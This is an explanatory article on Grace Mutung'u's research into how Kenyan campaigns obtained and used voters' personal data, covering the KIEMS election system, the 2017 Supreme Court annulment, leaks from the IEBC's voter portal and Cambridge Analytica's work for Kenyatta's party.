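# Grace Mutung'u on personal data, political micro-targeting and elections in Kenya

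## Who is Grace Mutung'u, and what does technology do in a Kenyan election?

Grace Mutung'u is a Kenyan lawyer and technology policy researcher who studies how governments, political parties and companies gather and use personal data, especially around elections. When she spoke at Harvard in October 2017, the Berkman Klein Center introduced her as an advocate of the High Court of Kenya and an associate of the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a technology policy forum (*Did Fake News Save Kenya from an Internet Shutdown?*, 2017). She had held a 2016/17 fellowship at the center from the Open Technology Fund, a US-funded body that supports internet freedom. She later became a research fellow at the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Her best-known work on elections is her 2018 report for the Berlin non-profit Tactical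 Tech on the use of voters' data in Kenya's 2017 campaign. She has since given evidence in the court case against Huduma Namba, Kenya's digital identity scheme.

Mutung'u came to voter data through internet shutdowns. Her fellowship dealt with "information controls", the technical, legal, political and social means by which governments regulate the flow of information, of which a shutdown is the bluntest. Uganda's government cut off social media and mobile payments around the 2016 election, saying it wanted to prevent rumours. Kenya's government left social media running in 2017, but Mutung'u, looking back on her fellowship, wrote that it tried to influence audiences with content it preferred, while the ruling party and the opposition each hired a political data firm. In a November 2019 interview, Women in Identity's *Grace Mutung'u*, she said this had shifted her interest to data and how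 it moves between private and public databases, since a government that uses the internet for its own political ends will not switch it off. Kenyans must also register their SIM cards, which ties each number to a named person, and she saw no safeguards on what the state might do with that link.

### Contested elections and telling names

Kenya's current system for running elections grew out of the disputed presidential election of December 2007. The electoral commission declared President Mwai Kibaki re-elected over Raila Odinga, who alleged rigging, and more than 1,000 people died in the violence that followed. Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, brokered a power-sharing deal that made Odinga prime minister. In 2010 Kenyans adopted a new constitution, which created 47 county governments and a new electoral body, the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC). To win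 outright, a presidential candidate now needs more than half of the votes, plus at least a quarter of the votes in 24 of the counties.

Kenyans first voted under these rules in March 2013, when neither main candidate was the sitting president. Uhuru Kenyatta beat Odinga by 50.07 percent to 43.31 percent, according to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Kenya (2013). His total was only about 4,100 votes above half of all those cast. Odinga challenged the result and lost. The two ran against each other again in August 2017, when Kenyatta was the incumbent.

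In both years the candidates led the same two broad ethnic and regional alliances. Kenyans have traditionally voted mostly along ethnic lines, as the EU Election Observation Mission noted in *Republic of Kenya General Elections 2017* (2018), and since the return of multi-party politics every president has come from the Kikuyu or the Kalenjin community. Many Kenyans have a name from the language of their community. Luo surnames often begin with O, Kalenjin ones with Kip- or Chep-, and most Kenyans would assume that someone named Kamau or Wanjiku is Kikuyu. A list of voters' names is therefore politically valuable, because anyone who has it can sort the voters into probable ethnic groups, and from there into probable supporters.

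Guesses about ethnicity based on names are often wrong for individuals. People marry across communities, neighbouring groups share names, and many families use Christian or Muslim names that reveal little. This hardly matters to a campaign that sends messages in bulk, because a misdirected text costs next to nothing. Mutung'u told Women in Identity that people had received messages targeted by their "tribal names" during the election. Many were poems or Bible verses about leadership, reworked to stir ethnic feeling while staying well short of hate speech.

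Political micro-targeting means using personal data to send different political messages to individuals or small groups of voters. Broad demographic targeting is older and doesn't need personal data. A party that buys time on a Kikuyu-language radio station is aiming at an ethnic group, but every listener hears the same message and the party doesn't need to know who they are. Texting voters by surname falls between the two, because the sender uses personal data to pick each recipient, but millions of people have surnames that suggest they are Luo. If the sender also knows each person's polling station, the group can shrink to a few hundred. Data-driven campaigning is a broader term for using data on voters to plan and run a campaign, whether or not the campaign tailors its messages. For example, a party can use registration figures to choose where to hold rallies without micro-targeting anyone.

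### How KIEMS works

Elections also produce their own data. After the 2007 violence, the government appointed a commission of inquiry under the South African judge Johann Kriegler. The commission found the counting and tallying so confused that many Kenyans had lost any confidence they had in the results. It recommended an electronic system to send each polling station's figures to a national centre. As the Supreme Court of Kenya recounted in *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017*, officials tested biometric registration before the 2010 referendum, then used technology in 2013 to register voters, identify them and transmit results.

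In *Kenya 2017 General and Presidential Elections* (2018), the Carter Center listed the failure of results transmission and doubts about the accuracy of the voter register among the main concerns of the 2013 election. The judges who heard Odinga's first petition had found several parts that officials had put together rather than a single register. Parliament responded in 2016 by amending the Elections Act to require one integrated system, which became the Kenya Integrated Elections Management System, or KIEMS.

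The system is used long before polling day, starting with the registration of candidates and voters. To enrol a voter, IEBC staff scan the person's fingerprints, photograph their face and copy the details from their national identity card or passport. In the 2016–17 registration they also collected phone numbers and email addresses, according to KICTANet's *Preliminary Observations on Technology Deployment in Kenya's General Election 2017* (2017). Campaigns need phone numbers to send bulk SMS, though a polling clerk with a fingerprint reader can work without them. The exposure of the register in 2017 became central to Mutung'u's research.

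On election day each polling station, serving at most 700 voters, has a KIEMS kit, essentially a tablet with a fingerprint reader and two SIM cards. The presiding officer logs in and scans a code on the printed register to load the voters for that station. Voters then place a finger on the reader. If the device cannot match the print, the clerk cleans the scanner and tries again. If that also fails, the clerk searches for the voter by identity card or passport number, which officials call the alphanumeric search. The presiding officer must approve this search with a password and write the voter's details on a separate form, because it would otherwise be an easy way around the biometric check. KICTANet's observers saw it used for a few people, mostly the elderly and manual workers, whose fingerprints the device could not read.

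Voting and counting are manual. In August 2017 voters marked six paper ballots, for offices from president down to county assembly member, and polling staff counted them by hand in front of the parties' agents. The presiding officer wrote the presidential count on Form 34A, which the agents signed. The officer then used the kit again to enter each candidate's total, take an image of the form, and send both over the mobile network.

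The law required this transmission to reach both the constituency and national tallying centres. Constituency officials add up their Forms 34A on a Form 34B, and the IEBC's chairperson adds up the constituency totals on a Form 34C. The typed figures allow quick provisional results. The image is the safeguard because anyone who has it can check whether the figures on the screen match the paper form that the agents signed.

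### What observers saw in August 2017, and what the court annulled

KICTANet sent 22 observers (25 by its later account) to more than 100 polling stations, which it described as randomly selected. Mutung'u was a KICTANet associate and part of an observer mission that year; Grace Githaiga, KICTANet's co-convener, signed the preliminary report of 11 August. In the first hour, the observers found that identification took about five minutes per voter and the whole visit up to twelve. Once the clerks had got used to the kits, identification took less than a minute. The batteries lasted, nobody resorted to the printed register, and officials solved each network problem within ten minutes, in one case by switching networks. At the stations observed, the results matched the Forms 34A on the IEBC's public portal. KICTANet's preliminary conclusion was that using technology to identify voters and transmit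 results from polling stations had made the election more efficient.

That same day the IEBC declared Kenyatta the winner with 54.27 percent to Odinga's 44.74 percent, a margin of about 1.44 million votes. Odinga's alliance said intruders had hacked the results. Tensions were already high after Chris Msando, a senior manager of the commission's technology, was tortured and murdered at the end of July.

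On 1 September the Supreme Court of Kenya, in *Election Petition 1 of 2017* (2017), annulled the presidential result. In their full reasons, issued later that month, the judges said they had seen no evidence of unlawful conduct in registration, identification, voting or counting. They faulted the IEBC for declaring a winner before it had received the Forms 34A from all 40,883 polling stations, and for relying instead on Forms 34B, some of doubtful authenticity. On 15 August, four days after the declaration, the IEBC admitted that it still lacked authentic Forms 34A from 5,015 stations, which accounted for up to 3.5 million votes, more than twice Kenyatta's margin.

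The commission argued in its defence that about 11,155 stations had no adequate 3G or 4G coverage. The Supreme Court did not accept this as a failure of technology. The judges reasoned that officials must have known where the network was weak, and that many of these stations were in counties with decent roads, where a presiding officer could have driven somewhere with a signal within a few hours.

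The commission's figure of 11,155 polling stations without coverage casts doubt on KICTANet's favourable finding. That is 27 percent of all stations, so a random national sample of 100 should have included about 27 of them, and the observers would probably not have seen every network problem resolved within ten minutes. Either the sample favoured well-connected places, which seems fairly likely with 22 people covering 100 stations, or the commission overstated the gap. In either case, KICTANet's evidence on fingerprint readers and queues is more reliable than its evidence on transmission.

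An observer at a polling station can watch the presiding officer type the figures and can photograph the confirmation message. The data then goes to servers in the IEBC's custody, where the observer cannot see who logs in, whether anyone alters a record, or whether forms from thousands of other stations have arrived. Checking the portal afterwards helps only for the stations the observer visited. The judges made much the same point about the international and domestic missions whose interim reports the IEBC cited in its defence, saying that hardly any had looked beyond counting and tallying at the polling stations.

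On 28 August the court ordered the IEBC to give the parties read-only access to its servers, and appointed two information technology experts to supervise. The commission withheld its internal firewall settings and supplied no properly certified results of its security tests. It handed over a hard disk of logs, already downloaded from a source it would not disclose, instead of opening its login records. On the afternoon of 29 August the parties got partial live access, which did not include the logs.

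When a party hides evidence, a court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party. The judges did so here. They accepted the petitioners' claim that either outsiders had broken into the system and interfered with the data, the commission's own officials had interfered with it, or the commission had bungled transmission and would not admit it, but they did not decide which. The Carter Center later wrote that the court had found no evidence of fraud or hacking. That is fair but incomplete, because the judges never received the logs that could have settled the matter and left the hacking claim undecided.

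The evidence favours the IEBC on the separate question of whether the declared result was accurate. The Election Observation Group, a Kenyan organisation, ran a parallel vote tabulation, in which about 1,700 observers recorded results from a representative random sample of polling stations. Its estimate agreed with the official result. The method needs no access to servers because it uses the counts at the stations, and large-scale tampering after that stage would have made the official result differ from the estimate. The EU mission checked more than 1,550 published forms and found arithmetical and procedural errors that did not consistently help either candidate. In *Transition to Subnational Democracy*, the political scientist Dominic Burbidge compared the declared result with a national survey taken some months later and found that they matched well. The survey is weaker evidence, since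 people asked months later may misremember or misreport their vote. Burbidge did not think his finding contradicted the judges, who had annulled the election because nobody could verify it.

For the rerun on 26 October, the IEBC standardised its result forms, changed KIEMS so that results could be sent only with the scanned image of the form, and gave parties and observers read-only access to its servers and logs. Odinga boycotted the vote, saying the reforms were inadequate, and Kenyatta won with 98 percent. The EU observers wrote that "technology cannot replace trust".

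### KIEMS in 2022 and the plans for 2027

The next presidential election went better for the commission. It had bought its main KIEMS technology from the election company Smartmatic under a 2021 contract, as Dawan Africa reported in *IEBC tender dispute raises bigger questions*, and it put the Forms 34A online so that newsrooms and ordinary citizens could add up the results themselves. Lawyers quoted in The Standard's *How 2017 Supreme Court annulment of presidential election is shaping IEBC's vote counting* attributed this caution and openness to the 2017 ruling. Odinga lost to Kenyatta's deputy, William Ruto, and again went to court. The Supreme Court of Kenya (2022) upheld Ruto's election. A recount had confirmed the IEBC's tally, and some of the evidence against it turned out to be forged, according to Nation's *Judges: Forgeries, lack of proof undid Raila Odinga's poll petition*. The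 judges also recommended restricting access to the election servers to prevent manipulation, whereas the complaint in 2017 had been that nobody could get access to them.

Court victories have not restored the commission's public standing. The EU Election Follow-up Mission's *Final Report* (2025) described public perception of it as largely negative and warned of insufficient and late funding before the general election of 10 August 2027. The IEBC told lawmakers that it needs 55,000 kits for that election, Radio Generation reported. It wants to retire 45,352 kits bought in 2017, whose batteries are ageing and whose manufacturer no longer supports them. Network coverage should be less of a problem than before. An internal survey in 2022 found that only 1,111 of 46,229 polling stations lacked 3G, according to The Star (2026). The same newspaper reported that some kits never came back to the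 central warehouse after the 2017 and 2022 elections and that the IEBC could not trace them. The missing kits are also a privacy problem because they give access to registered voters' data.

The IEBC planned to have its new technology in place by June 2026, as Citizen Digital reported in *Road to 2027*, but it didn't open the tender until August. In September the procurement review board found faults in the specifications and ordered the IEBC to correct and republish them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: IEBC Ordered to Rectify, Republish Kiems Kit Tender* (2026). Miru Systems, a South Korean company, then won the tender.

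At the start of December, a coalition chaired by David Maraga, who presided over the 2017 annulment as chief justice, threatened to sue. Its complaints, set out in allAfrica's *Kenya: Maraga-Led Coalition Threatens Court Action* (2026), include a central server at the national tallying centre and the price, which appears as 1.12 billion shillings in the award notices and 14 billion in reports of the bid. The coalition also objects that the registration software must record each voter's level of education, which has no bearing on the right to vote. In *IEBC commissioners divided as Miru Systems wins election technology tender*, Gachane reported that the commissioners are divided and that a meeting their chairman, Erastus Ethekon, called to explain the choice failed for lack of a quorum. Ethekon has told senators that the process is still active, with a 14-day window for review.

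## How did campaigns obtain voters' data and use it to target them?

Mutung'u's report for Tactical Tech, published in June 2018, was one of 14 country studies on the "influence industry", the non-profit's name for the firms and consultants that sell data and digital persuasion services to campaigns. Tactical Tech's *Tools of the Influence Industry* counted more than 40 data-driven methods in use worldwide and over 250 companies in the trade, though news coverage that year centred on Cambridge Analytica and micro-targeting. Much of the data in Kenya came from more ordinary sources, such as party recruiters, visitors' books and people who traded phone numbers.

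This account of Mutung'u's findings relies mainly on a published overview, Gary Wright's *Kenya: Data and Digital Election Campaigning* (2018), which is in Wright's words rather than hers. *Political Micro-Targeting in Kenya* (Mude, 2021), a legal article that cites her report by page, adds some detail.

### From the poll tax to the national ID number

The colonial government registered black households for the poll tax in 1901 and introduced the Native Registration Ordinance in 1915. Census-takers then sorted people into tribes, clans and sub-clans and mapped each to a place. According to Wright, this helped make ethnicity the basis for drawing administrative areas and identifying citizens. Africans also had to carry a pass called the kipande, which Mutung'u described to Women in Identity as a way to control people's movement.

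The modern national identity card is also political. Kenyans need one, or a passport, to register as voters. Politicians have run ID drives to enlist new voters, while officials have used the registration procedure to keep others out. People also need the card to get a phone line, a bank account or public healthcare, and often to enter office buildings.

The number on the national ID card is useful to data traders because it also appears in the voter register, phone companies' SIM records, mobile money agents' ledgers and visitors' books. A trader with two of these lists can use the number to match them person by person.

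### Where the lists came from

Kenyan law opens the voter register to public inspection so that people can spot errors and dead voters. A person who applies for a copy gets each voter's name, electoral area and a truncated ID number, according to *Kenya's Electoral Body Allegedly Sold Voter's Data to Politicians* (Maina, 2018). Candidates could also buy the 2017 register. These copies did not include phone numbers, although the IEBC had collected them during registration.

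Parties built their own lists, partly because the law required it. The constitution says every party must have a national character, so the Political Parties Act requires at least 1,000 members who reflect the country's regions, ethnic groups and gender balance. Mosero (2022) explained in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that each party must give the Registrar of Political Parties its members' names, addresses and identification details, and that the Registrar must make the list public. The membership rule was meant to discourage ethnic politics, but it gave parties a reason to record who their members were and where they came from. Mude, citing Mutung'u, reported that Odinga's Orange Democratic Movement (ODM) had signed up around three million new members by 2016.

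Kenyatta's Jubilee Party issued members with electronic smartcards, and ODM gave its recruiters a phone app. Aspiring candidates and local activists ran the registration drives, recording people's names, dates of birth, gender, phone numbers and polling stations. Some people were listed as members without their consent. Because the lists included both phone numbers and polling stations, a campaign could use them to send text messages to voters in a particular area.

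Bulk SMS agents also sold lists of contacts. Kenyans are used to receiving unsolicited advertising texts. Consumer protection rules require people to opt in, but Wright described unlicensed agents who build and trade databases of contacts. Political operatives said that campaigns commonly bought contacts and a package of texts from these traders at election time. Citing Mutung'u's report, Mude also described data brokers and the visitors' books in which guards record names, ID numbers and phone numbers.

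Mobile money agents keep similar ledgers. Maina had heard rumours that agents and guards were selling their records, but noted that there was no solid evidence. Collecting data directly from voters may have been among the most important methods. Mude cited Mutung'u for reports that a significant amount of the data used in 2013 and 2017 was collected this way, through grassroots campaigners and agents. Before 2019, no general law required those campaigners to tell people what the data was for.

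### What the IEBC's portal exposed in 2017

The IEBC ran a website where voters could check their registration before the August election. At the end of June, Kivuva, a member of KICTANet's mailing list, warned the list in a message headed *Poor show by IEBC* that anyone could harvest the site's data. Entering an ID or passport number brought up the voter's names, date of birth, gender, polling station, ward, constituency and county. Kivuva gave the example of 12345678, which returned a full record.

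Scraping such a site takes little skill, because a short program can submit one number after another and save every reply. There are 100 million possible eight-digit numbers, so a program making 100 requests a second would try them all in under 12 days if nothing slowed it down.

Mutung'u joined the discussion the next day. In her view, the law let people look up other voters' entries, so the question was which details to show and how to stop harvesting. She wondered whether the IEBC could learn from the tax authority's website for checking taxpayers' numbers. Chebukati (2017), in *Poor show by IEBC*, answered that, unlike the IEBC's site, the tax site asks visitors to solve a sum and uses numbers that are hard to guess because they are not consecutive.

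Kivuva had asked for a captcha, a puzzle that a person can solve but a simple program can't. Kivuva also wanted a challenge question, such as the voter's date of birth, to show that the person searching knew more than an ID number. KICTANet (2017) recorded that the IEBC added the captcha immediately but left other concerns unresolved. The portal still asked no challenge question and showed the full ID number and date of birth to anyone who entered an ID number.

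The captcha therefore dealt with mass scraping but did little about targeted look-ups. Someone who already had a list of ID numbers could type them in by hand. At 30 seconds each, one clerk could check nearly 1,000 voters in an eight-hour day, enough to be useful to a candidate in a single ward. The captcha also didn't protect the IEBC's text-message look-up service, or data that people had copied before the captcha was added. Mutung'u later told Women in Identity that some of the data "was harvested or bought from officials" in that period, but she did not say how much or how she knew.

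List members disagreed about whether a printed register was safer than a digital one. One argued in July that someone could scrape 18 million names and ID numbers from a digital register within minutes, but would have to retype a printed one. Rad! (2017), in *IEBC 2017 REGISTER OF VOTERS*, replied that photographs and text-recognition software would make retyping unnecessary. The IEBC did not put the full register online as a single file. Its link marked "Access Register of Voters" led only to statistics, which one member found laughable and another called dishonest.

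In 2021 police arrested a man suspected of mobile money fraud who had the names, ID numbers and birth dates of 61,617 voters from one western county. Police said his gang had broken into the IEBC's database, but CIO Africa's *IEBC refutes hacking claims* reported that the commission's chairman denied it. According to Biometric Update's *Alleged hack of Kenya’s biometric voter registration system denied by electoral agency*, the commission explained that it supplies voter data for particular areas for a fee, with a guarantee that personally identifiable information stays protected. A list of names, ID numbers and birth dates seems inconsistent with that guarantee. The 2017 portal had also shown all three, though that alone does not show where he got them.

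### How a register entry becomes a text message

The sources differed in what they held, and the gaps explain why traders needed to combine them.

| Source | ID number | Phone number | Polling station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register copies supplied on request | Truncated | No | Yes |
| IEBC portal, 2017 | Full | No | Yes |
| Visitors' books, mobile money ledgers | Full | Yes | No |
| Party membership lists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
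| IEBC's internal database | Full | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a woman visits an office in Kisumu and writes her name, ID number and phone number in the book at the entrance. A guard photographs the page and sells it. The buyer enters her ID number on the IEBC's portal, finds her ward and polling station, and records them beside her phone number. Her surname begins with O, so the buyer marks her as probably Luo. An SMS agent buys the list and offers it to candidates.

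A county assembly candidate then asks the agent for voters in his ward. He writes one message with blanks for the first name and polling station, and the agent's software fills them in and sends thousands of copies. The woman, who has never given her number to a politician, gets a text that greets her by name and tells her whom to vote for at the primary school that is her polling station.

Data circulating in 2017 made every step possible, but nobody has documented all the steps for any single message. An agent with a party list or a copy of the IEBC's internal database could have skipped the matching.

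### More personal appeals

Wright wrote that campaigns moved from broad demographic targeting in 2013 to more personalised approaches in 2017. His examples include texts from candidates, closed groups on WhatsApp and Telegram, adverts on social media and search engines, and the hiring of professional digital consultants, some of them foreign. These examples show that campaigns had more digital channels in 2017, but they are weaker evidence that the messages had become more personal, because the overview gives no count of targeted messages for either year and presents the adverts partly as a way to spread spending beyond billboards, radio, television and newspapers.

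Mude objected to calling the texts micro-targeting. Some addressed the voter by name, but the rest of the message was generic and went to everyone in the electoral district. He considered this ordinary targeting and reserved "micro-targeting" for messages that reflect a person's concerns or personality. He is right about texts that differ only in the greeting. The reworked poems and Bible verses are a harder case, because the senders chose recipients by their names. If Luo and Kikuyu voters in the same ward got different verses, the content varied with their personal data, even though the groups were large.

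Mutung'u used these verses to show how far the law lagged behind. She told Women in Identity that it was "really hard to say that political parties broke any rules". This holds for the content of the messages but is more doubtful for how campaigns sent them. Guidelines that the Communications Authority issued in July 2017 required the recipient's consent for political texts. Senders also had to use licensed providers, submit the exact wording in advance and put their name on the message. In Mude's view, unsolicited political texts were already illegal before the Data Protection Act. A candidate who bought numbers from an unlicensed agent and texted them even a harmless psalm would have broken the guidelines.

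WhatsApp groups were free of most of these restrictions, because the rules on wording and named senders did not cover social media. Some groups were for core supporters, who used them to share material and organise events. In others, supporters added people who had not agreed to join, which requires only a phone number. Mutung'u was more interested in groups that had nothing to do with politics. Kenyans set up WhatsApp groups for weddings, funerals and baby showers, and members usually keep posting after the event. Some of the jokes and memes they share are political, and she thought this kept voters in a permanent campaign, even with the next election three years away.

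A political joke from a cousin may well be more persuasive than a text from a stranger, and the campaign needs no data on the people who receive it. That also makes the effect almost impossible to measure from outside. The National Cohesion and Integration Commission, the state body that deals with ethnic hate speech, named 21 politically oriented WhatsApp groups that it said were spreading such speech. It was unclear how the commission saw inside closed, encrypted groups, and Wright reported speculation that someone had infiltrated them or members had leaked the contents.

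Paid adverts were easier to see, and Kenyans saw ones attacking Odinga's alliance on social media and in Google's search results. By the 2022 election, paid campaigning had extended to ordinary users. In *A question of influence*, Allen found an emerging market for hashtags and tweets.

### What CIPIT's survey adds

CIPIT published a separate study in May 2018, a month before Mutung'u's report. Its researchers surveyed people about the political texts they had received in the 2017 campaign and collected examples. They also interviewed companies that send bulk messages and asked the IEBC who could see its data. Of the 228 respondents, 96 percent had not given their phone number to any politician, and about 22 percent had received messages that used their first name. The texts came from candidates for the county assembly, the Senate and the National Assembly.

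This is good support for Mutung'u's claim that campaigns contacted voters who had never handed over their numbers. It is weak evidence of how common the practice was because, as Maina described the survey, all 228 respondents had received unsolicited political messages. Some may also have forgotten giving their number to a party recruiter.

CIPIT also asked where the data came from. The messages included the recipient's name and voting location, down to the polling station, with 70 percent accuracy. Phone companies and mobile money agents do not know where people vote. The researchers reasoned that only the IEBC has voter registration data, so "rogue officials" might have passed it to politicians.

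This reasoning has a gap, because campaigns could have produced the same texts without help from anyone at the commission. By CIPIT's account, the polling station appeared in the register copies that the IEBC released on request, and in 2017 anyone with an ID number could get it from the portal. Party lists also included it, along with a phone number. The error rate may also suggest that the data came from elsewhere, since a fresh copy of the IEBC's records should be more than 70 percent accurate. However, an old official list would also contain mistakes, because people change their phone numbers.

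Interviews gave better evidence of a leak. Bulk-messaging companies told CIPIT that politicians got voter data from the IEBC and then paid the companies to send the texts. The companies could have seen the lists, but they may have known the origin only from their clients. After the study appeared, two former county assembly candidates told The Star that voter data had been on sale. Wasuna's *How rogue IEBC staff minted cash from sale of voters' data* quotes one of them as saying that a voter's phone number, ID number, photo, age and polling station cost 3 shillings, about 3 US cents.

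The IEBC photographs voters when it registers them, but neither the portal record that Kivuva posted nor the public copies of the register included a picture. If the lists really had photos, an official database is by far the most likely source. But the claim comes from one unnamed politician, and no such list has been published.

Many people could have leaked voter register data. The IEBC told CIPIT that constituency registration officers can correct entries in their own constituency's register, that county technology officers have maintenance accounts, and that senior headquarters staff and the software vendor can view the data. With 290 constituencies and 47 counties, well over 300 people had access. A constituency officer alone would have had all the data a ward candidate needed.

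Wasuna used Nairobi, which had 2,250,853 registered voters, to illustrate how much money a seller could make. In this hypothetical sale, data on a quarter of them, about 562,700 people, would have brought in roughly 1.7 million shillings (about $16,000) from one buyer at 3 shillings each, though the newspaper printed 1.6 million. At the same price, data on all the voters in an average one of Nairobi's 85 wards would have cost about 79,000 shillings, or less than $800, which even very minor politicians could afford. The Star presented the sales by staff as fact in its headline, whereas CIPIT had called them possible.

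The IEBC denied any breach. Its communications manager said that it removes or truncates birth dates, ID numbers and phone numbers before it shares the register. That may be true of the copies it gave to parties, but it was not true of its portal in August 2017. He also said the commission had received no complaints that would justify an investigation. Only 3 percent of CIPIT's respondents, about seven people, had reported the texts to any authority, and the Communications Authority had no central system for handling complaints. CIPIT's suspicion about the IEBC's staff remains unconfirmed partly because the commission was waiting for complaints from voters, who had no way of knowing how the senders had got their numbers.

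## What did Cambridge Analytica do in Kenya, and how much did it matter?

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy in the SCL Group. It closed in 2018 after a scandal over data it had obtained from the Facebook profiles of tens of millions of people. The company had reason to exaggerate its work for Kenyatta because it used that work to attract other clients, while Kenyatta's party had reason to play it down.

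### What the firm did in 2013 and 2017

Most of what is known about the 2013 work comes from Cambridge Analytica itself. Global Voices' *Data and Democracy* (2017) quoted a case study from the firm's website, in which the firm claimed to have conducted 47,000 surveys on the ground. It said it had based a campaign strategy on voters' need for jobs and their fear of "tribal violence". It also took credit for an online campaign to mobilise young people. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told the UK Parliament that he joined SCL, the parent company, in June 2013, before Cambridge Analytica existed, so SCL must have done this work.

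Brittany Kaiser, another former employee, leaked internal files in January 2020 that also give the figure of 47,000 surveys. According to Nation's *How Jubilee reaped poll wins from ties with Cambridge Analytica* (2020), the surveys covered every county and asked about the economy, trust in politicians and the International Criminal Court, which had charged Kenyatta over the violence of 2007–08. The files lend the figure some support because they show that the firm made the same claim in private, but it remains the firm's own claim.

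Spread evenly over 47 counties, that is 1,000 interviews in each. A random sample of that size can measure a county's opinion to within about three percentage points. A campaign could learn from it that young people in one county worried more about jobs than about land. To identify those young people individually, it would have had to link the answers to a list of named voters. Bright (2017) reported in *After Trump, "big data" firm Cambridge Analytica is now working in Kenya* that the company correlated the surveys with online data, but did not explain how.

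The evidence for 2017 is better. The Star reported in May 2017 that Jubilee had hired the firm, which officials at State House, the president's office, denied. In March 2018 a Jubilee vice-chairman, David Murathe, told reporters that SCL's people "were basically branding and all that but not directly", as Africanews (2018) reported. The firm's staff also managed the party's website, and two still had working logins in October 2017, according to Privacy International's *Texas Media Company Hired By Trump Created Kenyan President's Viral 'Anonymous' Attack*. Alexandra Phillips, a British politician, first denied any involvement, then admitted in 2019 that she had written speeches for Kenyatta's team under a subcontract from SCL. In a 2017 recording described in Nation's *Agent in Jubilee’s 2017 Jubilee poll victory opens up*, she said she had been told to pose as an air hostess. The branding,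 the website work and the speechwriting can therefore count as documented.

The price is less clear. The first three sums below come from the leaked files, as reported by Nation and by the Kenyan political analyst Nyabola in *Cambridge Analytica and the End of Elections* (2020). The last appeared in Privacy International's *Voter Profiling in the 2017 Kenyan Election*, and most later accounts repeat it.

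| Sum | What it was for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 million of a $1.3 million contract | Payments from December 2015 to April 2016 | Documented |
| 328 million shillings (about $3.2 million) | A proposal for the 2017 election | Documented as an offer only |
| $3.9 million | First version of the 2017 proposal | Documented as an offer only |
| £300,000 a month | The 2017 contract, according to Phillips | Claimed by a contractor |
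| $6 million | A three-month contract in 2017 | Reported |

Phillips also gave a total of about $6 million, which is too high for a three-month contract at her monthly rate of £300,000. That rate was a little under $400,000 at 2017 exchange rates, so three months would have cost about $1.2 million, and $6 million would have paid for about 15 months. A longer contract is plausible, since Privacy International found that the firm had staff in Nairobi from late 2016. Phillips may also have taken the total from the newspapers.

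The boldest claims come from an undercover film that Channel 4 News, a British broadcaster, showed in March 2018. Mark Turnbull, a managing director at the firm, told people he thought were potential clients that it had rebranded Kenyatta's party twice, written its manifesto and run two rounds of 50,000 surveys. He also said it wrote Kenyatta's speeches and staged "just about every element of his campaign", according to Quartz's transcript. The firm said afterwards that its executives had been humouring the reporters to draw out their intentions. Other evidence supports the branding and some of the speechwriting, but the only support for the rest is Turnbull's sales pitch.

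None of this evidence shows that the firm profiled individual Kenyans. The firm told Bright in August 2017 that it was not compiling such profiles, and that harvesting data on the American scale was impossible in Kenya. This denial was self-serving, but it fits later evidence. Britain's data protection regulator concluded that the personal data the firm bought was mainly about US voters (ICO 2020). Nyabola found that one draft of the Kenyan pitch had only "XXXXXXX" under the heading for digital strategy.

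### The "Real Raila" adverts and the opposition's consultants

Many Kenyans blamed Cambridge Analytica for "The Real Raila", an anonymous online campaign against Odinga. In a video posted two weeks before the August vote, a man runs past burning houses in an imagined Kenya governed by Odinga. Privacy International traced both the campaign and "Uhuru for Us", a site praising Kenyatta, to Harris Media, a Texas company that had worked for Donald Trump.

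The Real Raila site shared an internet address with Harris Media's website, which is weak evidence by itself because unrelated sites often share a server. The site also carried the same Google Analytics tag as several known Harris Media campaigns. This is stronger evidence because a tag sends data about a site's visitors to one account. Privacy International also identified three Harris Media employees who had worked on the site. Harris Media did not respond to Privacy International's questions, and Jubilee's secretary-general said he knew nothing about the site. Cambridge Analytica denied any link to the campaign, and Privacy International did not allege one.

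Privacy International could not establish whether Harris Media had targeted the adverts at particular groups. Adverts above Google's search results don't require any data on voters, because the advertiser can pay for a search term such as a candidate's name.

Odinga's opposition coalition also hired a foreign firm, the American data company Aristotle, and the Kenyan authorities arrested and deported its chief executive shortly before the vote, as Nyabola recounted in The Nation's *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death*. Aristotle described its work as standard analytics and public relations. According to Nation, Odinga's party had turned SCL down in 2013, then tried to hire it for 2017 and was refused.

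### "The government owns the data"

Mutung'u thought people who focused on foreign firms were missing the larger risk. In June 2017, nine months before the scandal broke, she told the fact-checking site Snopes that the Kenyan state "owns the data; it does not need to mine it". Media manipulators elsewhere, she said, had to harvest data from people's digital footprints. Kenya's government already had national identity records and the names behind registered SIM cards.

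She pointed to a voter registration drive that Kenyatta's coalition had run in its strongholds that January. The drive added more than 238,000 voters, about a sixth of Kenyatta's margin in August. But a party can find its strongholds from published election results. The drive would be stronger evidence for her argument if the coalition had used identity records to find unregistered supporters, and Snopes reported no evidence of that.

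Her argument depends on the state passing data it lawfully holds to a ruling party that has no right to it. SCL's work elsewhere shows that this can happen. According to files described in Privacy International's *The Hindsight Files 2020*, Ghana's health ministry commissioned SCL to survey 30,000 households, and the company then used the answers to model votes for the ruling party. Wylie has written that the government of Trinidad and Tobago gave the firm census data with the names restored. No comparable transfer has come to light in Kenya. Electoral staff there are suspected of selling data, but apparently to any politician who paid, not just the ruling party.

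Mutung'u was at first cautious about Cambridge Analytica's role. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notes on her October 2017 talk, she said the firm "may have been responsible" for much of the false and negative content, and that other groups had produced false content for other parties. In her fellowship retrospective, written after January 2018, she stated without qualification that the ruling party, Jubilee, had relied on the firm "to target and influence potential voters". By then there was better evidence that the firm had worked for Jubilee, but still little evidence that it had targeted anyone. Her earlier caution about who made the content was justified, because the best-known attack campaign turned out to be Harris Media's.

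### Did fake news keep the internet on?

In the same talk Mutung'u suggested that fake news might have saved Kenya from an internet shutdown. "All indications were that there would be a shutdown," she said. She thought one reason it never came was that the government was benefiting from much of the false content and would have silenced its own side. She also accepted the explanations that false stories were motivating people to vote and that a shutdown may have been too politically damaging.

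She had led the research and writing of KICTANet's *Building trust between the state and citizens* (2017), a policy brief published before the election, which found no legal basis for a shutdown in Kenya. A seven-hour failure at Safaricom, which had 71 percent of mobile subscriptions, had cost the company an estimated 2.6 billion shillings (about $25 million) that June. Kenya's undersea cables also serve its landlocked neighbours. People could have seen a shutdown in only part of Kenya as an attack on one party's base.

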